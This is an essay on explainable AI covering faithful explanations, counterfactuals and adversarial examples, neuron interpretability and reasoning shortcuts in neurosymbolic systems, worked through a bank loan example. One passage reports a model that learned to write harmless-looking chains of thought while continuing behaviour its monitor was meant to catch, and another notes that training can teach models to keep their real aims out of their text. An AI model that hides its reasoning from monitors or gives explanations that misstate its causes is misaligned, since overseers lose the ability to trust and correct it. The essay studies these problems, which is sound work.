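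The proposal does not help when the model itself decides. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and they call usefulness a complement to faithfulness, "not a substitute for it". If the manager's note caused the refusal, the applicant could follow the model's seemingly practical advice, pay off the whole debt, and be refused again. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose experiments to measure usefulness but have not run them.

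### How much falsehood an explanation can contain

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), the philosopher Will Fleisher offers the most careful defence of explanations that don't match how the output was produced. He answers what he calls the rationalization objection, which holds that post hoc methods work differently from the model they explain and sometimes disagree with it, so they produce rationalisations rather than real understanding. Rudin's case against stand-in models is one source of this objection.

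Fleisher's main example is LIME, a popular explanation program. To explain a refusal, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The sum's weights show which facts mattered most for applications like this one. LIME's inventors used it on a classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies. Although the explanation was only approximate, it exposed the classifier's reliance on snow in the background.

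Like Páez, Fleisher argues that people can learn from inaccurate models, as scientists often do. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that the particles of a gas never interact, yet it explains how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Fleisher holds that a person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation that contains information about the causes and they can use that information, even if the explanation is not accurate in every respect.

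How widely Fleisher's idea applies depends on which falsehoods are harmless. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, tests it using the view from the philosophy of science that a good idealisation may distort only what makes no difference. At low pressure and high temperature, interactions between particles barely affect the quantities in the gas law, so ignoring them is harmless and helps people see what matters. Sullivan contrasts this with a nitrogen pollution model from the Dutch health institute RIVM. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. As a result, it attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and RIVM later dropped the assumption.

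One of Sullivan's tests removes everything that an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the model still gives the same decision. The analyst's rule for the bank's original formula ignores missed payments. It passes this test for the applicant with an income of 30, who would have been refused even with a clean record. It fails for someone with the same debt and a missed payment but an income of 41, who would have got the loan with a clean record.

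Sullivan concludes that LIME and the Shapley-based program SHAP often fail as idealisations. In one study she cites, the best method of this type matched the original model about 85% of the time. In another, researchers built models for which both programs failed to reveal the most important input. Counterfactual explanations can fail too, because the one that best explains a decision may differ from the one that best helps a person reverse it.

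Barez and colleagues borrow Fleisher's argument to explain why a chain of thought need not report every internal step. But the argument cannot excuse leaving out the hints. The tests select answers that changed to match the hint, so in most of these cases the hint made the difference to the answer, and an idealisation must keep what made the difference. Explaining 36 + 59 by the school method of carrying is easier to defend. It gives the right total, and the difference between carrying and looking up is harmless to someone who only wants to check the sum. But it matters to an engineer who wants to know which sums the model will get wrong, because a lookup table and a carrying procedure would probably fail on different numbers.

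Fleisher sets a stricter standard when a decision affects someone. If a bank tells an applicant that their income was too low, he writes, that must be what drove the decision, or the bank has failed to respect their right to an explanation. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) identifies a similar limit by separating two kinds of understanding. Post hoc methods can help people grasp connections in a model's behavior, but they do not show why it gave a particular output.

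### Matching behaviour or matching steps

Esposito would object that this holds machines to a higher standard than people, who also give reasons that did not lead to their decisions. Barez and colleagues offer three replies. First, in important matters, we can check what people tell us against documents and other evidence. Second, training can teach a model, even by accident, to keep its real aims out of its text, and people do not normally undergo such training. Third, we are allowed to inspect a model's computation more freely than people's thoughts.

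The first reply supports checking explanations, but the evidence need not come from inside the model. In *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a check that uses only the model's behaviour. They alter the factors in the prompt that a chain of thought presents as decisive and see whether the answer changes as the chain implies. If the bank's model gives the debt as its reason for refusing an application, someone can set the debt to zero and run the application again. If the model still refuses, its explanation was wrong or incomplete.

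The school method of addition would pass this check, since carrying predicts the right total for any two numbers. That seems acceptable for the applicant, who needs to know what would change the decision, not how the network stored it. But a behavioural check can miss a cause that the chain never mentions. Suppose the model refuses only when a debt and a discouraging note appear together. Removing the debt would reverse the refusal, so an explanation that mentions only the debt would pass without telling the applicant about the note. To find the note, the bank would also have to remove the other items in the file one at a time, including those the model did not mention.

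Pres and colleagues want developers to train models to pass such checks, but training a chain of thought can make it misleading. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, a model's reward depended partly on a monitor's assessment of its chain of thought. The model learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing the behaviour the monitor was meant to catch. Rewarding a match between text and behaviour is safer than rewarding text that looks good, but the model could still learn to match them only on the kinds of changes that developers think to test.

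## Whether explanation needs features that mean something to people

A counterfactual explanation is found by searching for the smallest change to an input that alters a model's output. For a loan application, that change is usually something the applicant can understand, such as a higher income. For a photograph, the search usually produces an adversarial example, which looks unchanged to a person but which the network confidently misclassifies. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) ask why the same search explains the loan decision but makes the image classification more baffling, and they conclude that "there can be no explanation without semantics".

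### One search, two results

Both searches look for an altered input x′ that minimises

d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the original input, f is the model and d measures distance. The result might be an income of 46 for the applicant with an income of 30, but for a photograph it is a long list of tiny changes in brightness. Browne and Swift point out that there is no mathematical distinction between a list of pixel values and a list of incomes and debts. They infer that the difference lies in what the numbers stand for.

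The bank's formula can show this without any photographs. Suppose the bank stores two other numbers instead of income and debt: u, which is income plus debt, and v, which is income minus debt. The same model then becomes

score = 1.5v − 0.5u − 10 (the last term only if the applicant has missed a payment)

The applicant has a u of 38 and a v of 22, and still scores 4. The bank could truthfully say that a v of 32.7 would have led to a loan, but that would mean nothing to the applicant. If they knew how the bank calculates u and v, they could work out that they needed to earn about 5.3 more and owe about 5.3 less. An explanation can use unfamiliar inputs, as long as somebody relates them to something familiar.

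Browne and Swift allow a sign to be loosely related to its meaning. Whether a unit inside a network means "whiskers" depends on how reliably its activity correlates with whiskers. They also separate meaning from justification. A counterfactual showing that an applicant's race decided a job application explains the decision, even if it only gives people grounds to reject it. An auditor would struggle to find the same fault in a system that judges photographs, because no single pixel represents race.

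Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed counterfactual explanations, had already noticed the overlap with adversarial examples. They thought that adversarial examples came from unsuitable distance measures, which favour tiny changes to many inputs over larger changes to a few. Browne and Swift agree that people prefer short explanations, but they cite experiments by Jiawei Su and colleagues in which changing only one pixel was usually enough to make a network give a wrong answer. The change was visible and as short as an explanation could be, but it did not explain the network's answer.

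Wachter and colleagues also suggested that adversarial images do not describe possible situations, because such specific patterns of noise would not arise naturally. Browne and Swift accept that these patterns are unlikely to arise by chance. But people manufacture images all the time, and researchers have fooled networks by printing adversarial images and photographing them with poor cameras.

### The true label

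Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies that the same search can find both counterfactuals and adversarial examples, but an adversarial example must be misclassified and a counterfactual need not be. Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits is always right. Starting from a 3, the search might find a similar-looking 9, which the classifier labels as a 9. This 9 is a counterfactual, but it is not an adversarial example because its label is correct.

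Freiesleben also requires a counterfactual to be the closest input with a different output, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose. An unnecessary change can make an explanation misleading, though it does little harm to an attack. If a bank explained a woman's rejection by describing a successful applicant who had a higher income and was also a man, she might conclude that her gender had counted against her, even if the model ignored gender.

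Given these distinctions, explanation does not depend entirely on whether the inputs mean something to people. In one of Freiesleben's cases, an applicant gets a loan by claiming to have two more pets than she has. This is an attack, even though people understand what the input means. Conversely, researchers have made counterfactual images that people can understand. When a program turns a five into a six, a viewer can see that the stroke at the lower left distinguishes the two digits, although no single pixel means "stroke".

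The digit shows that people can sometimes find meaning in a whole image when its separate inputs have none. This refutes Browne and Swift's claim if it requires each input to be meaningful, but not if it requires only that the explanation as a whole be meaningful, because the viewer still understands the change as a stroke. Freiesleben defines a counterfactual explanation as a presentation that a person can understand, and agrees that the difference between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples is "semantic in nature".

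The true label also depends on meaning, because people must know what an output is supposed to be about before they can call it wrong. People can look at an image of a digit and agree on what it shows. But Browne and Swift note that a loan decision creates the outcome, so there is no independent fact to compare it with. A refused applicant never gets the chance to show that they would have repaid. Freiesleben applies the term "adversarial" only to inputs that have a true label, so for many disputed refusals this criterion can't settle whether the input is adversarial.

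Freiesleben also plausibly explains why the search usually produces adversarial examples for images. There are vastly more possible images than training images, and training images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with a different output is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the network's labels for such inputs are unreliable. This is less likely to happen with a table that has only a few columns.

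Freiesleben also discusses a theory from Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that networks rely partly on patterns that predict the right answer well but that people do not notice. If so, some adversarial examples accurately show what the network used. They fail as explanations only because people cannot recognise the pattern, as Browne and Swift would expect.

### When an attack gives the same answer as an explanation

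Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the programs that people use for the two purposes. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, the smallest change in straight-line distance that raises the score by m is

change = (m / sum of the squared weights) × the list of weights

The refused applicant needs 16 more points, and the weights on income and debt are 1 and −2. The straight-line counterfactual from the earlier discussion of distances is therefore a change of 16/5 × (1, −2), which means earning 3.2 more and owing 6.4 less. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that, with suitable settings, two well-known attack programs give the same answer as Wachter and colleagues' method. For other settings, they prove limits on how far apart the answers can be. The limits are tighter for people whose scores are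 close to the threshold.

They then tested the programs on real data about people's incomes, criminal records and credit. Some programs follow the direction that changes the score fastest. Others use a network that generates artificial records, so that they search only among realistic ones. For the income and criminal data, the researchers compared which inputs an attack and an explanation changed most. The average rank correlation, where 1 means an identical ranking, was between 0.90 and 1.00 when both programs used the same kind of search, and between 0.63 and 0.86 when they used different kinds. So the kind of search affected which inputs changed most more than whether the program was designed to attack or to explain.

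The experiment's design favoured agreement. All the programs used straight-line distance, and the explanation programs could change every input, including ones that no applicant could change. A bank that ruled out such changes would get less overlap. Even so, the results support one of Browne and Swift's claims, that when the columns of a table have familiar meanings, a program written for attacks can produce a readable explanation.

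Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether a bank that gives out counterfactuals is helping people trick its model. That depends on whether the applicant actually pays off 6.4 of debt or only types a lower figure into the form. The model receives the same number in both cases, so the search is mathematically the same whether its result is used as honest advice or as an attack.

### Whether a network's sums have to be reversible

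Browne and Swift think it might still be possible to explain networks that work on pixels. If researchers knew what the units inside a network stood for, they could give counterfactuals about those units instead of about pixels. In their invented example, a network labels an image "building" because neuron 41435, which usually responds to hubcaps, has an activation of 0.32. If the activation had been 0.87, the label would have been "car". They argue that researchers must either find such meanings inside networks or concede defeat.

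The computer scientist Walid Saba, writing for Communications of the ACM, concedes defeat. His argument has three premises:

1. There can be no explanation without semantics.
2. There can be no semantics unless a whole can be broken down again into the parts that composed it.
3. Composition in neural networks cannot be undone.

It follows that nobody can explain a neural network. To support the third premise, Saba imagines that neuron 41435 has only two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with weights w₁ and w₂. Its activation is then w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights make this sum equal 0.87.

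The sum 0.87 does not by itself show which contributions produced it. But people who want to explain a decision can also use the weights, which are fixed after training, and the inputs, which a computer can record during the run. They can multiply each input by its weight to get its contribution, without reversing the sum. If the inputs were 0.6 and 0.3 and the weights were 1.2 and 0.5, the contributions were 0.72 and 0.15.

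Ordinary symbolic programs also lose information when they add. In a later post, *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, Saba contrasts networks with a program that understands arithmetic and can explain why 3 × (5 + 2) is 21. The 3, the 5 and the 2 can't be recovered from 21, just as the inputs can't be recovered from 0.87. The program can explain the result because it still has the expression. The loan formula loses information too. A score of 4 could also belong to someone with an income of 4, no debt and a clean record, yet the formula is one of the easiest models to explain.

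Saba takes the second and third premises from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a 1988 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. They observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if thoughts consist of parts that the mind can rearrange. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network theory of the mind could not explain it unless the network implemented a symbolic system, a possibility they accepted. Their argument is a serious challenge to such theories, but it leaves open whether people can explain a network's output from a record of its run.

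A better version of Saba's objection is that the record contains only numbers. Knowing that one input contributed 0.72 is little help if nobody knows what that input represents. Saba makes this claim in a later post, where he calls the small features inside networks "semantically meaningless". Whether they are meaningless is an empirical question that reversing sums will not settle.

### Taking a structure apart again

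In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky gave the classic reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He showed how a network could store a structure as a pattern of numbers from which the structure's parts can be recovered exactly. He called the pattern a tensor product representation.

Take the statement "Ann lends to Ben". It has two roles, lender and borrower, filled by two people. Suppose that

- Ann is (1, 2) and Ben is (3, 1)
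- lender is (0.6, 0.8) and borrower is (0.8, −0.6)

To bind a person to a role, multiply each number for the person by each number for the role. This gives a two-by-two grid for each pair, and adding the grids stores the whole statement:

```
Ann as lender      Ben as borrower      "Ann lends to Ben"
0.6   0.8            2.4  −1.8             3  −1
1.2   1.6      +     0.8  −0.6      =      2   1
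```

None of the last four numbers stands for Ann, Ben or either role. But the lender can be found by multiplying each row by the numbers for the lender role and adding the products. The top row gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and the bottom row gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), which is Ann. The same steps with the numbers for the borrower role give (3, 1), which is Ben. If Ben lends to Ann instead, the grid changes to 2.6 and 1.8 in the top row and 2.2 and −0.4 in the bottom row.

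This works because the two roles are at right angles, so reading out one removes the other. If the roles were multiples of each other, the sum would lose the information. Whether a network's composition can be undone therefore depends on how the network represents things.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the parts of such a pattern are not really present in it, so they cannot cause anything the way the parts of a written sentence can. They also objected that nothing forces a network to use these patterns. Both points matter for a theory of the mind, but to explain one network, it is enough to find out whether it uses such a pattern. Researchers can test this with swaps, as they did for the network that added three numbers.

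### What researchers have found inside

Browne and Swift knew of a few neurons that seemed to mean something, including one that responded to many kinds of sports ball, but they thought these were exceptions. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars, which seem to have nothing in common.

The usual explanation for such mixtures is superposition, the idea that a network uses combinations of neurons to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example in which only pairs of neurons have meanings. Neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread".

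To find such combinations, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity h of a layer as

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed combination of neurons, and each f measures how strongly that combination is present. Training penalises both errors in the approximation and large totals of the f values, so only a few of the thousands of available features are active for any one input. People or language models then name each feature by studying the inputs that activate it.

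Some of these features clearly affect what a model does. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* (2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in their model Claude. Claude then mentioned the bridge in its answers even when it was irrelevant, and stopped when they reversed the change.

The same researchers could trace which features were active at each step of a run. They asked Claude to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features connected with "rabbit" were active before Claude began the second line, which ended with that word. This explanation follows meaningful parts through a network's computation, which Saba's argument rules out. However, the tracing method replaces parts of the network with a more readable imitation, so Rudin's objection to stand-in models partly applies.

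By 2024 and 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, much of the early excitement had faded. Different teams got different features from the same model. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection. On practical tasks such as lie detection, the features generally did no better than simpler methods. Features from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can also score well on the usual summary measures. A readable label is therefore weak evidence of what a feature does until someone changes the feature and checks the effect.

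In an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had given up on single neurons too soon. He had co-written the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that he now interprets the neuron as responding to pointed shapes. It also responds to pool tables, but not to a snail's shell or a dobermann's face. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) adds that he revised the essay two weeks later to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have a V shape in common.

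Cammarata also audited language models, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves. He estimated that about 90% of these halves in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that about 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

For an older model, GPT-2 XL, the figure rose from 1.7% in 2023 to about 70% in a sample of 500 neurons. But the two figures measure different things. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that the earlier count included a neuron only if a short automatic description captured more than half of the variation in its activity. A neuron can have one main function and still fail that test, for example because it also responds weakly to many other things. In *I Can See Everything* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz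 also warns against treating the jump from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose. In one of Cammarata's own examples, which IBTimes UK describes, a neuron responds to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but people have no concept that covers all three. Such a neuron is less arbitrary than one that mixes poetry and dice, but a person would still need its history to understand it.

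Nanda's other worry is harder to answer. As Hindustan Times reports it, understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons can do something quite different in combination. In a lending network, one neuron might respond mainly to debt and another to postcode. Someone could label both correctly and still not know that together they lower the scores of people in one district.

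Saba's claim that these features are all meaningless is no longer believable. But an explanation has to identify the parts of a model that made the difference to a particular output, and nobody can yet show that the parts of a large model that people can understand always include them.

### What makes a number mean something

Researchers usually name a neuron after the inputs that activate it. This assumes that a number inside a network can be about hubcaps or debt, and philosophers disagree about what would make that true.

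*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) begins with another refused loan. A network called SmartCredit gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550, and her bank turns down her mortgage application. The bank shows her the network's calculations, but she wants to know what makes the number 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness.

Cappelen and Dever argue that looking inside a neural network will not reveal what its outputs mean. They compare this to looking for the value of a banknote in its molecules. A banknote has value because of how people use it, and they think words and outputs likewise get their meaning from relations to the outside world, a view called externalism. The philosopher Saul Kripke developed a version of it for names. On his account, a speaker can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman while knowing almost nothing about him, because the name reached the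 speaker through a chain of people that leads back to Feynman.

SmartCredit never took part in such a conversation, so Cappelen and Dever propose that its training played a similar role. Programmers labelled past cases "high risk" or "low risk" and adjusted the network until its outputs matched. On this theory, the output is about high risk because the training tied it to cases with that label.

Exactly what a model's output means is unsettled. If a programmer wrongly labels three reliable borrowers "high risk", the output might mean "high risk", as the programmer intended, or "high risk or one of these three people", which is what the labelled cases have in common. If the training cases are invented, there may be no fact about who was risky beyond the programmer's opinion. The applicant in the loan example could reasonably ask what the labels were based on, because a model trained on loan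 officers' opinions predicts something different from one trained on repayments.

Adversarial examples raise a related problem. If a few stickers stop a network from recognising a stop sign, perhaps it was only detecting some complicated pattern that usually goes with stop signs, and not the signs themselves. Cappelen and Dever point out that calling this a mistake assumes that the output was about stop signs. So Freiesleben's test of whether an input is misclassified already relies on a theory of what outputs mean.

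Cappelen and Dever conclude that it is a mistake to look for a model's reasons in its computational structure. Like Esposito, they note that people explain their decisions without knowing anything about their neurons. But their conclusion is too strong. Outside relations may determine what "high risk" means, but they do not determine which facts led to Lucie's score, since two networks with the same training history could weigh her late payments differently. Cappelen and Dever admit that they have not given Lucie a way to get a justification from SmartCredit, only a theory of how its outputs could have content that needs justifying.

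The two kinds of research are more compatible than the dispute makes them seem. When researchers show a network thousands of photographs and find a neuron that responds to hubcaps, they are already relating the neuron's activity to things outside the network. They then look inside the network to find out whether that neuron affected a particular output.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers asks for more than labels. He wants to interpret AI systems the way people explain each other's actions, using beliefs and desires about whole propositions, such as the belief that it is hot outside. He sets researchers the challenge of "thought logging", recording all of a system's relevant attitudes of this kind over time.

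A list of active features falls well short of that. If features for "debt", "applicant" and "brother" are active in the bank's language model, the list doesn't show whether the model represents the applicant as owing money to their brother or the reverse. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how the model binds people to roles, as in Smolensky's example. They would also need to know whether the model represents the statement as true, as doubtful or only as something written in the file.

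If the manager's note caused the refusal, a complete log might record that the model judged the debt to be 8 and the manager to be against the loan, and that it aimed to agree with the manager. The applicant could understand every line and would learn about the note even if the model's written reasons omitted it. No current method can produce such a log for a large language model.

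## Whether symbolic systems mean what their symbols say

In a neurosymbolic system, a symbol's name, such as "pedestrian" or "debt", records only what the designers intended it to mean. They choose and name the symbols before training starts, which seems to remove the need to search for meaning inside the network. But the network may learn to use a symbol for something else, and the system can still satisfy every rule and give the right output.

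This is a reasoning shortcut. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) traces it partly to how developers usually train these systems. Labelling every image with the concepts it shows, such as a pedestrian, is expensive, so developers often supply only the correct final outputs. Training then doesn't compare the concepts the network predicts with what the image shows.

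### A pedestrian reported as a red light

Suppose a self-driving car follows the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian." If its network reports every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops whenever it should. But when someone crosses in front of the car while the light is green and a passenger asks why it stopped, the system explains that there is a red light. The step from the red light to stopping is valid, but the explanation is false because the light is green.

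The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network. An ambulance may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for people. If it used this network with those rules, it would drive on towards a pedestrian. A proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would also mislead engineers, because it would rely on the network's own "pedestrian" symbol.

Marra and colleagues describe an even simpler failure. A network is given three images of digits and only one rule, that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by labelling every image 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats this trivial solution as a different fault from that of the driving system, which learned a second interpretation that fits its rule.

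The bank could have the same problem. Suppose a network reads income and debt from each applicant's documents, the bank's original formula turns them into a score, and the bank trains the network only on correct scores. The network could subtract twice the debt from the income itself, then output the remainder as income and 0 as debt. (If the remainder is negative, it could output an income of 0 and a smaller debt.) For the applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 8 and a missed payment, it would output an income of 14 and no debt. The score is 14 − 0 − 10 = 4, which is correct. But if the bank based a counterfactual explanation on these symbols, it would tell the applicant that they needed an income of 30, which they already have.

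### Counting the readings that fit

Marra and colleagues call this an identifiability problem. Something is identifiable if enough data would leave only one possibility for it. Here, a way of reading the inputs is identifiable if it is the only one that produces the right outputs.

Let g be the concepts really present in an input, α(g) the concepts the network reports, and β the rules that turn concepts into an output. A reading α fits the training data if

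β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the data

The intended reading, α(g) = g, always fits. Any other reading that fits is a reasoning shortcut.

*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) shows how to count the readings of the concepts that fit the data. The method assumes that the data include every combination of concepts, that the network can learn any reading, that each input shows its concepts unambiguously, and that the rules give one output for each combination. If n combinations lead to the same output, the network can report any of the n for each of them and still produce the correct output, which allows nⁿ readings. Multiplying these numbers for all the outputs gives the total.

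For the driving rule there are four combinations:

| In the scene | Right action |
|---|---|
| Neither | Go |
| Red light only | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Stop |
| Both | Stop |

One combination leads to "go" and three lead to "stop", so 1¹ × 3³ = 27 readings fit, and 26 of them are shortcuts. The count already assumes examples of every combination, so more of the same data would not reduce it. For the task of deciding whether three bits contain an odd number of ones, each answer has four combinations, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 readings fit.

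Whether shortcuts exist depends on the rules, the data, the training objective and the network. A rule that gives every combination of concepts its own output allows none. With two yes-or-no concepts, 2 × first + second has a different value for each of the four combinations, while "first or second" has only two values. Missing data add more shortcuts. A network that has seen only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 could read the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 and still get both sums right.

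The training objective matters because it could penalise wrong concepts as well as wrong outputs, and the network matters because it may be unable to learn some readings. For example, 16 readings fit the task of saying whether two bits differ, but if the same network has to read each bit separately, only two are left, the right one and the one that swaps 0 and 1.

### How common shortcuts are

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, tested three well-known neurosymbolic methods on the three-bit task and on adding two handwritten digits, with training data that covered every combination. They repeated the training until each method had 30 runs with nearly perfect outputs. All of these runs had learned a shortcut on the three-bit task, as had 83% to 100% of them on addition, depending on the method. When they made the network read each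 bit or digit separately, no run learned a shortcut.

Reading digits separately was not enough when the training data were incomplete. In another test, the training set had only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, each with two even digits or two odd ones. The researchers used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a system finds most instances of something with few false alarms. The methods scored between 85 and 99 on the sums but below 1 on the digits.

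They also used real driving scenes, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. The method they tested scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. The low concept score is not entirely due to shortcuts, because a network trained directly on concept labels scored only 60.3. The difference between the two concept scores, about 21 points, is a better estimate of the loss from training on actions alone.

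The researchers chose several of these tasks because they allow shortcuts, so the percentages are weak evidence about neurosymbolic systems in general. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, built a larger set of such tests and concluded that getting good concepts is a "far-from-solved problem". Marconato and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 overview that it is difficult to know how often shortcuts occur in real applications.

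### What the remedies achieve and cost

The driving rule shows how much some of the remedies can achieve in principle:

| Added to the training | Readings that still fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| Concept labels for one of the three "stop" combinations | 9 |
| Concept labels for all three | 1 |
| A requirement that the input can be reconstructed from the concepts | 6 |
| The ambulance's emergency rule as a second task | 4 |

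Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy. In the tests on real driving scenes, labels raised the concept score from 39.4 to 60.5, but the action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. The main drawback is the work of labelling. A flexible network can learn the labelled combinations correctly and still misread the others, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations. Developers can use a large pretrained model to supply the labels, but according to the overview, such models get even basic concepts wrong.

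Training on several tasks that share concepts can work as well as labelling. In the driving example, all four remaining readings report pedestrians correctly and differ only in whether they also report a red light when a pedestrian is present. In a 2023 experiment by Marconato and colleagues, networks trained on sums of digits scored about 0 on the digits themselves, those trained on products scored between 38 and 78, and those trained on both scored at least 98.

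The second task needs its own correct outputs, and some tasks would still allow wrong readings. In the earlier example, a network that had to give the sum of two digits and say which one is larger could still read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6. If it had to give the sum and the product, it could still swap 4 and 5, because swapping them changes neither their sum nor their product. The overview is therefore wrong to state that only the correct reading would remain in that case.

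Reconstruction adds a second network, trained to rebuild the input from the reported concepts. This prevents the first network from reporting different things as the same concept, so it could not label every digit 0. But it still allows swaps, because a network that reports red lights as pedestrians and pedestrians as red lights has lost no information. On the three-bit task, reconstruction reduces the number of readings that fit from 65,536 to 4! × 4! = 576. In the test with 16 pairs of digits, adding reconstruction alone did not improve the concepts, and it lowered one method's score on the sums from 98 to 76. Rebuilding a street scene is also much harder than rebuilding a digit.

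Sometimes developers can change the rules instead. If a car's rules also state that a light cannot be red and green at once, a network that recognises a green light can no longer report a red one when someone crosses. This requires an expert who can see which rule is missing, and it doesn't work for addition, whose rules are fixed. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) instead proposes using an ontology to guide the network towards some concepts without strictly ruling out others.

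Combining remedies often works better, but not for every method. In the test with 16 pairs, the researchers combined concept labels, reconstruction and a term that encourages the network to use all the digits. Two methods then scored above 96 on the digits, but the third scored only 47.

### Systems that show their doubt

If developers cannot remove the shortcuts, they can try to make the system uncertain about the affected concepts. Ordinary neurosymbolic systems tend to be very confident even when their concepts are wrong. A method called bears trains several networks, usually five to ten, and encourages each to find a different interpretation of the concepts that still fits the data. One might report pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse. The networks and their average all give the right action. But the networks agree only about green lights and disagree about pedestrians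 and red lights, so users know to distrust those two concepts.

A single network often cannot express this kind of doubt. According to *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026), a system should give equal probability to concepts that the data cannot tell apart. For a scene with one pedestrian, suppose that means a 50% chance of a pedestrian only and a 50% chance of a red light only. Many systems treat concepts as independent to save computation. If each concept has a 50% chance, such a system gives a 25% chance that neither is present, and the rules would then give a 25% chance of driving on. It therefore cannot both get the action right and represent its doubt about which concept is present.

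Using several networks avoids this problem, but developers must train them all. A newer method, NeSyDM, uses a single, more flexible network and matches or improves on bears in tests of how well its confidence reflects its accuracy. Neither method corrects the concepts, but developers can use the uncertainty estimates to decide where to spend money on labels. The 2026 overview reports that asking people to label the concepts with the highest uncertainty under bears reduced shortcuts with fewer labels than choosing concepts by an ordinary system's uncertainty.

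### Information that leaks past the concepts

Developers of a concept bottleneck model start with a list of labelled concepts and train a network to predict them. A simple final layer, often a weighted sum, then calculates the output from those predictions. In principle, a person can read the predicted concepts and see everything that affected the output.

In practice, a concept's value can carry information about other things, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a bank's model has a concept "heavy debt" with a value between 0 and 1. The network might give 0.91 to heavily indebted people in one district and 0.95 to those in another, and the final layer could use the difference. The explanation would then cite heavy debt even though the district had changed the decision. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that leakage also makes it harder to intervene.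 A loan officer who changed the value to 1 would unknowingly erase the information about the district.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs by leakage, which is how much more a predicted concept reveals about the output than the concept's true value does. In one training run of each, the standard design scored 0.052, two more elaborate ones scored 0.098 and 0.108, and a fourth, ECBM, scored 0.002. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the output from the image instead of from the concepts. A low leakage score therefore does not make an explanation faithful, because the concepts may not produce the output.

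One remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before the final layer uses it. This leaves much less room for hidden information, but it also discards legitimate detail. The bank's model would treat a debt just above the limit the same as one five times larger.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that the case against leakage is weaker than it looks. When the list of concepts is incomplete, a model may need other information to predict well, and the paper finds no clear definition of interpretability by which leakage makes such a model worse. It adds that partial explanations are still useful and that experts give them too. This is a good defence of a model that openly combines named concepts with other, unnamed information, but it doesn't help the applicant whose explanation mentions only debt, because they cannot know that anything is missing.

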